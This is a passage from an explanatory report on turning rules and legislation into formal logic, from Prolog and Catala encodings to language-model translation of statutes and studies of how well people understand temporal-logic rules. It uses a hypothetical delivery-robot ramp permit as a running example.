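On an airline's baggage fees, three of the four models gave the exact answer at least 94% of the time with the policy translated into logic, while no model exceeded 38% by reading the policy and answering directly. On income tax, all four scored 31% with the logic. Because four different models got the same score, the logic they shared was probably at fault, and the researchers acknowledge gaps in some of the translations. On workplace rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol", the models scored 93% to 97% with the logic and 95% or 96% without it. The logic didn't help there because the hard part was judging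 whether somebody was under the influence.

The five-second limit in the ramp rule is a measurable quantity, like the weight of a suitcase, so logic should help with it. "AI should not encourage racism" is closer to the workplace rules, because someone still has to judge each case.

### Forty rules at once

Suppose a city has 40 requirements for its robots, and a model has a 95% chance of translating each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. On average, two would be wrong, and no one would know which ones.

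A 95% success rate would be far above anything in the table. Each translation would have to be right 98.3% of the time for a 50% chance that all 40 are right, and 99.7% of the time for a 90% chance. A check that caught and fixed four out of five errors would raise the success rate for each rule from 95% to 99%, and the chance that all 40 are right to 67%.

Real errors are probably not independent, because the rules share words. If errors cluster, the whole set is more likely to be right, but many rules could also be wrong at once. If 25 of the 40 rules use "near", one bad definition makes all 25 wrong. The city can therefore define "near" once, outside the formulas, and have wheelchair users and engineers check that definition before a model translates anything.

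## What has turning legislation into code shown about lost meaning?

A city that translates its robot permit into logic has to define words like "near", and each definition changes what the permit requires. The longest record of this problem comes from legislation, which researchers and governments have been turning into programs since the 1980s. Statutes are a good test because elected representatives have already approved the words, so anything a program adds or leaves out is a change they did not vote for.

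Rules as code means publishing or drafting legislation with a version a computer can run. Some teams encode a law already in force, and others draft the English and the code side by side. In a 2020 report for the OECD, Mohun and Roberts hoped this would make government decisions more predictable and easier to trace.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates the practice of turning legislation into code from New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and the French tax administration has written parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales encoded its Community Gaming Regulation, and its consumer agency used the code to build a compliance tool. Tax and gaming rules are fairly well suited to code because they are full of amounts, dates and conditions.

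### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In the summer of 1983, computer scientists translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain that they chose the Act partly because it was self-contained and no case law had yet complicated it.

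The first section of the British Nationality Act 1981 makes a person born in the UK a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. This rule translates into Prolog almost word for word. The next subsection treats abandoned newborns as born in the UK to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows otherwise, but it doesn't specify when their citizenship begins. By analogy with other children it should begin at birth, but nobody knows exactly when a foundling was born, so the programmers used the date on which the child was found. They call this a reasonable approximation that would be easy to change. The date will rarely be off by more than a few days, but the programmers chose it rather than Parliament.

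Prolog also treats any statement it can't prove as false. This seems to suit the foundling rule, with its "unless the contrary is shown", but Sergot and colleagues still call their treatment of the negative conditions problematic. Elsewhere, this turns missing information into a "no". If its camera failed, a robot that worked this way would conclude that nobody in a wheelchair was nearby.

The team had to rewrite earlier rules when it reached later sections of the Act. Parents who marry after a child's birth can make the child legitimate, which affects who counts as the father under the Act. The team therefore had to replace "X is a parent of Y" with "X is a parent of Y on date Z" in every rule that had parenthood among its conditions.

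Sergot and colleagues left vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. The program gives a qualified answer instead, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This makes the condition explicit, but an official must still decide the hardest part. The researchers say they were applying rules mechanically to individual cases, not simulating legal reasoning. They found fewer ambiguities than they expected, and could usually work out the intended meaning easily.

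Critics of programs that encode legislation are concerned about who has the authority to decide what the law means. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, treats "interpretative authority" as one of the issues that code-driven law raises for people's legal protection.

### Catala puts the code beside the law

A statute usually states the general rule first and may not reach an exception for several pages, whereas a program usually handles the special cases first and ends with a rule for everything else. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language designed around the statute's order.

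Under the first paragraph of section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their home pay no tax on the gain if they have owned it and lived in it for two of the last five years. A later paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A reader who stops after the first paragraph may wrongly conclude that the whole gain is untaxed.

A Catala programmer and a lawyer encode such a text together. They first list every person, date and amount that the law takes for granted, then copy each paragraph of the law into the file and write its code directly underneath. Making the list raises questions that a reader can easily miss. One is how many days "two years" means, which is 730 because a regulation fixes the year at 365 days for this purpose. Another is whether the years of owning the home must overlap with the years of living in it.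 They need not, and the code shows this by keeping two separate lists of dates.

Exceptions have a fixed form:

⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- result ⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, and the part after the bar is the general rule. The program tries the exceptions first.

- If exactly one exception applies, its result stands.
- If none applies and the condition is true, the general result stands.
- If none applies and the condition is false, there is no result.
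- If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

Suppose the robot permit gives robots five seconds to leave a ramp, with one exception of ten seconds in icy weather and another of two seconds when the walk signal is counting down. On an icy day during a countdown, both exceptions apply. Catala does not choose between them, so somebody has to mark one as overriding the other. The same conflict could remain in an English permit for years, until a company's lawyer argued for ten seconds.

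Catala reports the conflict only when the program runs on a case where both exceptions apply, so someone still has to think of testing an icy ramp during a countdown.

When Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official program. They also used a proof-checking tool to prove that the core steps of turning Catala into ordinary code are correct. That proof doesn't cover whether the Catala file matches the statute. The match depends on how well the lawyer and the programmer read the paragraph of law above their code, so people still have to do the most critical part, the validation.

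### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Programmers can get very different results even when they encode a speed limit, which ought to be one of the easiest laws to turn into code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and their colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

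In an invented example, the speed limit is 50 km/h and a sensor records the car's speed every second. The car does 52 for a minute, drops to 50 for two seconds, then does 58 for half a minute.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 90 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Every stretch more than 5 km/h above the limit | 1 |
| Every stretch more than 10 km/h above the limit | 0 |

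Programmers turning a speed limit into code had to decide where one offence ends and the next begins. The law never had to define this, because a police officer with a speed gun takes one reading. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers also had to choose between enforcing the letter of the law and tolerating small infractions. On hills, the test car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. The programmers' lack of legal training probably explains some of the variation in their results, but a lawyer couldn't have learned how to count offences from the speed limit either.

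Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

The ramp rule has the same counting problem. Suppose a robot blocks the ramp for 60 seconds while a wheelchair user waits. Counted per encounter, that is one failure. A program that checks the formula every second will count 55, one for each check made more than five seconds before the ramp clears. A limit of 1 failure in 5,000 means little until the city decides what counts as one failure.

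Even people with legal training encode the same law differently. In late 2020 three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded the same four sections of the Copyright Act, which list uses that don't need the owner's permission, such as research and parody. They already knew each other from a larger encoding project. Their code was 4.27% similar on average. The next week they met for two hours to agree on names for the key terms, then separately encoded three other sections, and the similarity rose to 57.64%.

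These figures overstate how much the three coders disagreed about the law, because they largely reflect how the code was worded. If one person writes "person_copies_work" and another writes "work_is_reproduced", the code looks different even though it may mean the same thing. Only three people took part, and the two weeks covered different sections. Even after agreeing on terms, the coders still interpreted provisions differently. They struggled with vague words, sentences whose structure could be read two ways, lists that might not be exhaustive, and overlapping provisions. Some questions couldn't be settled in advance because they depended on the facts of a future case.

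A later team tried a stricter method on many of the same sections. The coders named each building block according to one of five sentence patterns and marked obligations and permissions before writing the rules. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint without peer review, reports that two groups of four did significantly better than the three assistants had. It also repeats an anecdotal estimate that a good coder can code four or five pages of law a day, and that many burn out. At that rate, a 40-page robot permit would take one coder eight to ten days.

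Involving both lawyers and programmers may not solve the problem. Escher and colleagues asked individuals and teams from computer science and law to each build a tool that tells laypeople whether a statute applies to them. Their early results, in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, show considerable variation in how people understood and encoded the statute, which resources they used and how confident they were. The differences in confidence are worrying because users can't see them, and a tool built by a team that guessed looks much like one built by a team that checked.

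### Is a wheelchair a vehicle?

In 1958, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what a rule against vehicles in a public park forbids. It plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, and that nobody who writes a rule can foresee them all. He later called this open texture. Unlike vagueness, it can affect a word that looked clear until something new came along, such as a delivery robot in the case of "vehicle".

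A program has to decide, so an engineer might write:

vehicle(x) ↔ motor(x) ∧ weight(x) > 20 kg

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". The formal rule forbids cars and most delivery robots and allows bicycles and roller skates, which sounds sensible, but it also bans Emily Ackerman's power wheelchair. A park warden following the English rule would never have stopped her, even without a written exception.

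The engineer can add an exception for wheelchairs, then one for ambulances. Lon Fuller, who disagreed with Hart, imagined veterans who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but Fuller thought you couldn't decide whether the rule forbade it without asking what the rule was for.

Many of the adjustments that wardens and police officers make when enforcing a law are not written in it. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient and leave room for discretion. That assumption no longer holds when enforcement is automated, but the text of the law stays the same. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light turns red. Someone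 chose that number, and it applies equally to a careless driver and one whose brakes were wet.

They propose keeping human judgement somewhere in the process whenever a city automates another part of it. For instance, cameras could record every blocked ramp while a person decides which cases deserve a fine.

Human enforcement also brings error, bias and corruption, as audience members pointed out when the speeding study was presented. A wheelchair user who has often been told "it was only a minute" may well prefer a fixed five-second limit to an official's idea of a reasonable wait. But someone with the authority to make rules should choose that limit. According to Robohub, the speeding results are a warning against leaving such choices to outside contractors.

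### A correct program for an unlawful rule

Some failures are plain mistranslations. Merigoux and colleagues report that French military pay includes 174 different bonuses and supplements. Contractors tried three times to modernise the software without any contact with the people who knew the statutes. As a result, military spouses received a paycheck of three cents. In the United States, nearly a million people received the wrong Covid relief payment, or none, because the tax authority implemented the rules incorrectly. In both cases, someone could in principle have found the mistake by comparing the program with the legal text.

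The Australian government's "Robodebt" system matched welfare records against tax data and raised debts against people it flagged as overpaid. Hundreds of thousands of those debts were wrong, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. In 2023 a Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

The trouble was income averaging. The tax office held income figures for long periods, often a whole year, while benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The system spread the income evenly across the fortnights. For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the system would count A$500 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate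 that she owed money.

The program correctly divided by 26, but its designers relied on the false legal premise that an average is enough to prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A careful reader of the code could have caught a translation error, such as dividing by 24, but a verifier would have certified this program because it did what its designers wanted.

A robot permit could fail in this way too. Suppose the city's lawyer wrongly believes that a delivery robot has the legal status of a pedestrian and may therefore wait on a ramp. An engineer could translate every rule based on that belief perfectly, and comparing the formula with the permit would not reveal the mistake. Testing the rule on real cases whose right answers people already know can reveal it. Testing averaging on a few hundred benefit claimants with complete payslips would have been enough to show that it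 wrongly assigned debts to honest people.

### What happens when models translate statutes

Encoding legislation by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models. These models are generally poor at writing logic accurately, as the tests on programming tasks showed, and legal text is harder still because it contains nested exceptions and references to other documents.

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) has a model write each provision as Python code that keeps the hierarchy of sections and subsections, so that an exception stays attached to the rule it limits. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) has one model write the code and a verifier check it in a loop. It separates three questions for every provision: whether it applies, whether somebody complied, and what follows legally. In the ramp example, separating these questions would stop a company from counting days without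 wheelchair users as days of compliance.

Measuring the quality of the results has proved harder than producing them. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot had two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, each turn the same 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin, a format software testers use in which every scenario reads "Given … When … Then …". Ten software-engineering students rated the 60 specifications on five-point scales, with two students per specification, for a total of 120 assessments.

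The share of ratings in the top two categories was 95% for relevance, 100% for clarity and 94% for completeness, and in 92% of ratings the students said that the specification would save significant or maximum time. There was no reliable difference between the two models. But the study had no reference answers, so it measured the students' opinions of the specifications. The students could read Gherkin well but weren't required to have any legal training. Even so, a quarter of the completeness ratings were below "fully complete", and the comments mentioned omissions and invented content.

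In one published example, a provision on egg products sets limits for egg solids, water and bacteria, and also requires the products to meet a standard in a separate regulation. Both models wrote tests for the percentages, but neither wrote one for the separate standard. Claude mentioned that standard in the introduction to its specification, and Llama left it out altogether. An egg product that violated only the separate standard would pass every scenario. The researchers print the two specifications to illustrate a different issue, whether each scenario has a single purpose.

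*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators judged 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be as good as or better than versions made by people. Someone would have to read all of GPT-4's versions to find the 40% that were judged worse.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it unsafe to keep writing laws in English and have software parse them without verification. Writing laws as code from the start is more rigorous, but few people are fluent in both law and logic. The paper recommends that models translate, formal systems verify and humans adjudicate. For a public rule, the hard part is finding people to adjudicate.

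It also reports that DAPRECO, an existing formal version of the EU's data-protection law, contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define terms. Definitions make up nearly two-thirds of the total. A city that budgets for translating 40 robot rules should therefore expect much of the effort to go into defining words like "near".

### Does it help to write the code before the vote?

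Supporters of rules as code can reply that most of these troubles come from encoding a law too late. If drafters wrote the code while they could still amend the text, they would find ambiguities in time to fix them. Sergot and colleagues made this argument in 1986, and credited the lawyer Layman Allen with making it in 1957. Home Office officials who had been involved in drafting the Nationality Act told them something similar in January 1984, long after Parliament had passed it.

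The examples partly support them. Encoding revealed questions about when a foundling becomes a citizen and how long a year is, and a drafter could answer each in one line. The speeding experiment is less encouraging. All 52 programmers had to decide what counted as one offence, but any one of their programs, on its own, would have looked like a straightforward version of the speed limit. The ambiguity became obvious because the researchers could compare 52 programs.

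A city can copy that part cheaply by having two or three engineers encode the draft permit separately, run their versions on the same logs, and send every difference back to the panel. Suppose a log shows a robot leaving the ramp for half a second and rolling back. If one version accepts this and another doesn't, the panel learns about the case while it can still change the wording. The method fails when all the engineers make the same assumption, as three people from the same company might.

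Legislators also leave some terms open on purpose. "Good character" lets an official consider a person's whole life, and replacing it with a list of convictions would make the rule clearer but arguably worse. A program that checks a robot's compliance could keep such terms by giving qualified answers, as the Nationality Act program does. It might answer, "The robot complied, if the obstruction was unavoidable," and a person would then decide case by case what counts as unavoidable, as the warden does with vehicles in the park.

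This weakens the proof, because a verifier can't show in advance how somebody will judge a future case. It can still show that a robot always leaves the ramp within five seconds unless one of a few listed exceptions applies, such as a dead battery or a person pushing it back. The city would then need human judgement only for those exceptions, and could publish each decision to guide later ones.

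## Do people understand a formal rule when it is shown to them?

A city that wants residents to approve a rule for delivery robots could show them the formula after a short lesson on the symbols, or show them an English version that follows the formula line by line. Many researchers assume that people can understand a rule presented this way. They call formal rules "interpretable" because every symbol has a definite meaning and a dozen symbols are far easier to inspect than the millions of numbers in a neural network.

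### Capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They recruited 62 adults, mostly from a volunteer pool that includes members of the general public, and emailed research groups to find some experts. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods. The researchers lowered some participants' self-ratings because a few thought that everyday arithmetic was formal logic.

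The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and the red players never moved. For each question, a participant saw a map and a rule in signal temporal logic that limited the routes blue could take. The participant then chose one of three answers:

- the rule is valid, because every route that satisfies it wins
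- the rule is invalid, because no route can satisfy it
- the rule is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose

Suppose a rule requires blue always to stay two squares away from red and eventually to reach the flag. Following this rule doesn't guarantee that blue wins, because blue could reach the flag and stay there forever. The rule never requires blue to return home, so the third answer is correct.

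After instructions and some practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 of 60 rules. The rules came in three formats: the formula itself, a version with English words in place of symbols and each condition on its own line, and a decision tree.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. This was better than the 33% expected from random guessing, so they did get something out of the rules. But they would have scored about 50% by answering "valid" every time, because half of the rules were valid.

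Participants did not score significantly better with the English version or the tree than with the formula, even though they preferred the English. Several said it was closer to natural language. If a city asked residents whether a rule was clear, they could therefore say yes without understanding it.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in how people ranked.

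### Looking for one good outcome

Most mistakes came from accepting rules that allowed blue to lose. People misjudged these rules more often than they judged them correctly, though they were usually right about valid rules. Siu and his co-authors suspect that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped once they had found it.

Somebody who reads the five-second rule will probably picture a robot that rolls off the ramp and stays off. That robot satisfies the rule and behaves well, so the rule seems fine. This reader would not notice that the rule also allows the creeping robot, which rolls off the ramp for only half a second at a time.

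Participants were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right (the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation), so asking people how sure they are would not identify the wrong answers. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Siu and colleagues also searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed formal rules were interpretable to people. Three cited relevant social science, and none included a test of the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors. The search was small, but if even one in ten such papers included a test on other people, a sample of 25 would miss them all only about 7% of the time.

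### How far the result carries over to the ramp

The grid game differs greatly from encountering robots on a pavement. Participants had no reason to care about the blue team and didn't know how often such rules tend to be valid, whereas a wheelchair user knows from experience how robots misbehave. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, lost nothing for a wrong one, and had no software to help them. Choosing among three answers was also harder than answering yes or no.

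The ramp rule is also shorter than any rule in the experiment, where the rules had between 17 and 49 symbols. Length was not a significant factor, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex rules. A resident with a single ramp rule and ten minutes to think might well do better than 45%, but checking 40 rules would be closer to the experiment, except that the rules could also interact.

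Siu and colleagues' experiment undermines the general claim that formal rules are easy to check because they have exact meanings. The researchers don't claim that their figure predicts how well people would do with real robots.

### Trained people misread the logic too

Two researchers at Brown University attended a talk on using linear temporal logic to plan robots' movements. The talk opened with a short tutorial on the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed that it contained a mistake. This led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) to survey students and researchers over two years. In the three later rounds, 57 students and 29 researchers who had used the logic before answered questions about simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights. Another 11 students thought aloud as they answered.

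The students got 23% to 24% wrong when they translated formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for both groups of students and 28% for the researchers.

Many of the errors came from a consistent but wrong idea of what an operator means. Here are some of these misunderstandings from the Brown surveys and a follow-up, with the examples changed from lights to the ramp. The operator X means "at the next moment", which here is one second later, and U means "until".

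| Formula | What people took it to mean | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| near → ¬blocked | Whenever someone is near, the ramp is clear | The ramp is clear if someone is near at the very first moment, and nothing after that |
| ¬blocked U crossed | The ramp stays clear for as long as she hasn't crossed | The same, but she must also cross at some point |
| F ( blocked ∧ X G ¬blocked ) | The ramp is blocked at exactly one moment | The ramp is blocked at some moment and never again after it, with any number of blockages before |
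| G ¬( X X X blocked ) | No robot stays on the ramp for three seconds in a row | After the first three seconds, no robot may ever be on the ramp again |

Leaving out "always", as in the first row, was the most common error in writing formulas, and the researchers made it too. About half of the 57 students misunderstood the second formula. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the awaited event to happen, so if the woman changes her mind and goes home, the robots have broken the rule even though they kept the ramp clear.

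The third mistake comes from assuming that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A company could block the ramp repeatedly and still comply, as long as it stopped in the end.

The follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested students in Britain, US students who were new to the logic, and people at a research symposium on a version of the logic for sequences that end. Everyone translated in both directions and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

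| Who answered | Does this sequence satisfy the formula? | Put the formula into English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium attendees and colleagues | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US beginners, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same US class, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the groups didn't all answer the same questions. The researchers suggest that the experts, who were busy with a conference, may have rushed the harder questions, whereas the British students answered theirs as homework. But the order of difficulty is the same in every row. Guessing would get half of the first column's questions right, so the beginners who got 27% wrong were only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

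None of these people had software that could show them what their formulas allowed, and the questions were abstract. But the formulas were very simple, and the researchers suspect that people would misunderstand realistic ones more often.

### The same trouble with an older notation

Engineers also use a notation called Z, which uses sets and logic to describe what a program must do. Siu and colleagues describe two earlier lines of research on how well people read it.

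Rick Vinter and his colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z and found that they often fell back on the habits of ordinary conversation. One habit was matching bias, which means treating a case as relevant because it shares words with the rule. For example, four incident cards might each have a fact about the wheelchair user on one side and a fact about the ramp on the other, with the visible sides reading "someone near", "nobody near", "ramp clear" and "ramp blocked". To check the rule "If someone is near, the ramp is clear", many people turn over "someone near" and "ramp clear", because the rule mentions both. But a clear ramp can't break the rule, whether or not someone was near. The other card to turn over is "ramp blocked", because someone may have been near.

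(The psychologist Peter Wason invented puzzles of this kind. Greenman and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much the result depends on the context of the rule.)

Vinter's participants also reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to things in the real world, because they drew on what they knew about those things. This is a problem for the ramp rule, since people already have ideas about how a polite robot behaves. Years of experience were the best predictor of correct interpretation. Short courses helped people to read Z but not to interpret it correctly.

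Andreas Bollin and a colleague got more encouraging results from students in a class on specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications, and 63% about operations that the specification left incomplete. Siu and colleagues point out that they were in the middle of a course on the subject and did best at recognising symbols.

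### Does it help to work through examples?

The same laboratory followed up its 2023 experiment with one that required people to show their work. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave 55 people ten rules each from a similar game and asked only whether each rule guaranteed a win.

One group could answer straight away, while the other two first had to draw routes on the map. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three routes that satisfied it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, software also told people whether each route satisfied the rule and rejected any that didn't. After three failed attempts in a row, they could give up and guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

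Overall accuracy was 65%. It was 62% in the group that answered straight away, 66% in the group that drew routes, and 67% in the group with feedback. The differences were not significant.

Accuracy rose from 45% in the first experiment to 65% in the second, but the second offered two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would give 50% instead of 33%. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew about 17% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The second set of rules was longer, at 43 to 97 symbols, so there may have been some real improvement. The researchers also excluded people who had clearly stopped trying, which would have raised the average.

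The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its main comparison covered 45 people, about 15 per group, so the true effect of drawing routes with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +16 points. Even so, there is reason to expect little benefit from this kind of exercise. One losing route proves that a rule is faulty, but someone who imagines only well-behaved robots can easily draw three winning routes for a faulty rule.

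### Studies where people did better

Some newer experiments have had happier results, with easier tasks or better-prepared participants.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested an interface called ASQ-IT, which people with no training in logic used to ask about the behaviour of an AI driving a car. A query could specify the AI's position relative to another car at the start and end, and constrain what happened in between. The software translated each query into temporal logic. Participants could express such queries and mostly understood the results, although some found the instructions hard at first.

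This is evidence that ordinary people can use temporal logic if they never have to see it. However, one of the two main causes of wrong answers was that people didn't understand the constraints on what happened between events, and most of those people chose to ignore them. Ignoring such a constraint in a search query adds a few irrelevant results, but ignoring it in a safety rule can remove the protection the rule was meant to give. For example, a robot that is off a ramp when someone arrives and when they leave may still have rolled across their path in between.

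*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compared the standard notation for temporal logic with one meant to be easier to read, which breaks a long formula into levels. The formulas described instructions such as placing a circle first, then a diamond and a star in either order, then a heart. People answered faster and more accurately with the levels, though the standard notation was good enough for a simpler task. All of the participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the researchers excluded those who scored poorly on the objective questions. The result therefore applies to people who could already read temporal logic fairly well, and not to those who struggle with it, whom a city would worry about.

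### Explanations written by language models

A language model can produce an English explanation of any formula, at any length and as often as a resident asks. One might hope that these explanations make the formula itself unnecessary.

Newcomb and Ochoa studied models that translate requirements into temporal logic. They had each model write one or two paragraphs on why its formula matched the requirement, and they also recommend ltl2timeline, an existing tool that draws a formula as a timeline. The aim was to let non-experts check the translation, but by non-experts they mean software developers without training in logic, not the general public.

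However, no developers or members of the public took part in the experiment. Its two research questions were how accurate and how consistent the models were. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the formulas themselves and reported that the explanations were particularly helpful for the difficult ones. But they could also read the formulas, so they would have noticed if an explanation didn't match.

One of their 15 requirements illustrates how a non-expert could be misled. It permitted a manual override except under two special conditions. The models usually wrote a formula meaning "If neither condition holds, the override is permitted", and only about 17% of their attempts were right. The equivalent for the ramp would be:

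G ( ¬near → may-stop )

In English, this is "Robots may stop on the ramp if nobody in a wheelchair is near." Nearly everyone who hears that sentence will take it to mean that robots may not stop there when somebody is near, but the formula contains no such ban. When a wheelchair user is near, the left side is false, so the rule is satisfied whatever the robots do. A resident given this accurate translation would therefore approve the rule without realizing that it forbids nothing.

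Explanations are probably more useful for showing how a model interpreted the words. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 137 errors in the incorrect formulas, and 61 of these were phrases the model had dropped or events it had defined badly. A resident could catch many of those from a plain list, such as "I took 'near' to mean within three metres" and "I left out the part about broken robots". Another 23 were logic errors that could make a formula count as satisfied when someone had violated the requirement. To catch one of those, the reader has to work out what the formula allows, and an explanation of why the formula is correct doesn't encourage them to do that.

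A more promising kind of explanation would describe the worst behaviour that the formula permits. For the original ramp rule, a good model might produce the explanation "A robot could roll back onto the ramp every five seconds." None of these studies tested such explanations on the public.

### Is the problem the symbols or the consequences?

Symbols don't seem to be the main obstacle. Replacing them with English produced no clear improvement in the 2023 experiment, and Bollin's students did best at recognising symbols. Notation still makes some difference. Greenman and colleagues found that students used the operator X more accurately when it was called "next_state" instead of "after", and in Kuhn's experiment people understood controlled English a little better than a formal notation. These gains are only a few points or apply only to particular words, and a careful designer can get most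 of them.

Words with unexpected meanings are a bigger problem, because they remain after the symbols are translated. "Until", "eventually" and "if" look familiar but mean something slightly different in logic. Teaching helps. The British students, who had attended a lecture, correctly answered 92% of an earlier set of questions on standard temporal logic. But a city can't give every resident a lecture and homework, and the researchers' results suggest that some misunderstandings persist after years of use.

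The hardest part of understanding a formal rule seems to be working out its consequences. Trained people made mistakes only 2% to 8% of the time when they checked whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. To judge a rule, a reader has to consider every sequence it allows, most of which they have never imagined. The two kinds of study had different participants, though, so we can't attribute the whole gap in accuracy to the task.

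The feedback group in the 2024 experiment is a better comparison. Software showed its members whether each route satisfied the rule, so they didn't have to work that out from the formula. They still had to think of a route that would lose, and they scored 67%, against 62% for people with no help. This suggests that thinking of bad cases may be a large part of the difficulty, though the groups were too small to be sure. It also fits the 2023 results, where people approved rules because they hadn't thought of the bad case.

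More lessons in logic or a friendlier notation would do little about that. Siu and colleagues suggest training people to look for ways to break a rule, as auditors are trained to do, or showing them several rules and asking which one works. They did not test either idea in their study.

It may be easier to have a computer search for scenarios. A solver can find the case where the robot rolls back onto the ramp, and a resident can call it unacceptable without knowing any logic. In experiments on the PICK tool, Prasad, Austen and colleagues found that people did significantly better when they rated concrete scenarios than when they saw the candidate formulas.

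## Can people check a rule by looking at what it allows and forbids?

Residents can check a rule without seeing it. An organiser describes a short sequence of events at the ramp and asks a resident whether it would be acceptable. A program checks whether the rule's formula allows the same sequence. If the answers differ, either the rule needs changing or the resident has understood the case differently from the engineer.

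Here are five cases for the original five-second ramp rule.

| What happens | The rule | A resident's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user arrives, and the robot on the ramp drives away after three seconds | Allows | Fine |
| The robot drives away after 20 seconds | Forbids | Not acceptable |
| The robot leaves after four seconds, rolls back half a second later, and repeats this for a minute | Allows | Not acceptable |
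| A wheelchair user stops beside the ramp to take a phone call, and a robot stands on the ramp for a minute | Forbids | Fine |
| A robot stands on the ramp for a minute while a man with a walking frame waits in the road | Allows | Not acceptable |

The creeping robot and the man with the frame show that the rule is too loose (unsound), and the phone call shows that it is also too strict (incomplete). Residents need to judge both good and bad behaviour, because if they saw only bad cases, a rule that forbade everything would pass.

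People who judged whole rules for Siu and colleagues probably approved so many faulty ones because they hadn't pictured the bad outcome. When people judge examples of what a rule allows and forbids, someone else has to come up with that outcome, and a computer can do it.

### Finding cases worth asking about

The simplest method is random simulation, in which a program generates thousands of crossings with different arrival times, speeds and numbers of robots. If two versions of the rule differ on 1% of these situations, the chance that n random cases all miss the difference is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If they differ on one situation in 10,000, getting below 5% takes about 30,000 cases.

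A solver can check whether two rules differ with one search in each direction. Call the original rule A, and call B a repaired version in which the ramp must also stay clear until the person has crossed. The solver first looks for a sequence that A allows and B forbids (A ∧ ¬B), and here it returns something like the creeping robot. It then looks for one that B allows and A forbids (¬A ∧ B). If neither search finds anything, the two rules agree on every sequence the solver can represent.

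People don't need to review all 299 cases, because a computer can evaluate both rules on each one and show people only the cases where the rules differ. A bigger problem is that random cases reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulator. If the simulated robots always drive off once they have left the ramp, the creeping robot won't appear in any run.

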